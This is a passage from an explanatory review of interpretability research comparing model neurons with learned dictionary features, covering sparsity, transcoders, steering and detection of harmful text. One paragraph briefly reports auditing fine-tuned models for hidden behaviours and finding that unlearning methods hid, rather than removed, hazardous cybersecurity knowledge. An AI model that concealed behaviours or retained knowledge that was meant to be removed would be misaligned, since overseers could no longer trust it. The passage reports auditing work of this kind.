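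Facts are spread across more neurons. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation of one fact may therefore be long but still readable.

In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined whether neurons are useful for safety work. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using the neurons' top texts, descriptions and lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind found something similar when it compared dictionary features with linear probes.

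Neurons did better at steering, where they worked about as well as trained methods even though they are already part of the model. They also compare well with dictionary features, which did poorly in AxBench, although the tests were different.

They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning keeps every neuron in its place, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Shone and Dunlap used the same approach on models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

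### How many neurons, and on which texts?

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, and critics soon tested others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

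Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less sparse than it appears from the headline figure of 7.8%.

The number of neurons per token is a serious objection to trying to understand a whole model, because nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts. It is a weaker objection to using neurons for particular questions, because keeping the loss low on every kind of text is much harder than explaining one behaviour. Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons to explain subject-verb agreement.

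inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. When the router sends similar tokens to an expert, the expert's neurons have fewer kinds of text to respond to. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of model. testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model must learn from the prompt, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A neuron that detects one thing in ordinary documents might do something else on such inputs, and these inputs often matter for safety. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could hide large errors on rare text.

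Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher previously at Apollo Research, has a more basic doubt. He argues that models seem to carry out more separate computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. If so, some computations must share neurons, and describing single neurons will not be enough. Heimersheim agrees that researchers had misread many neurons as having several meanings, but worries that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. These comments came before the technical paper. The paper's experiment with weak activations answers part of the worry about examples, but not the argument that computations outnumber neurons.

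### Which dictionaries neurons could replace

Transcoders compare least favorably with neurons in late layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in the late layers of Gemma 3, features that closely match a single neuron account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. Larger transcoders didn't yield many more reliable features. In one with about a million features, only 22,000 recurred in a second training run, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

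The study also replaced an MLP layer with its most active neurons, corrected by one learned linear map. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

Learned features still have clear advantages over neurons. The researchers looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature for a phrase contained that phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. A mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons reached 20.1%. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had features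 specifically for red. Neurons were also harder to interpret than features once weaker activations were included. For finding a narrow concept or working on the early layers, there is still good reason to use a dictionary of learned features.

This evidence is mostly about MLP layers. Goodfire's two Llama dictionaries describe the residual stream, as do the ones behind Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama. The residual stream also contains the attention layers' output, which need not correspond to any MLP neuron. The case for neurons therefore applies much less to these dictionaries than to transcoders.

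Neurons make results easier to share because everyone who has the model has the same neurons. "Layer 28, neuron 2760" identifies the John neuron without a dictionary's name, width, sparsity level or training seed. A researcher studying an MLP layer could reasonably start with its neurons and use a dictionary only for what the neurons miss. If Goodfire closed its atlas as it closed Ember, its descriptions of the neurons would disappear unless somebody had saved a copy, but anyone with the model could still find the neurons and describe them again.
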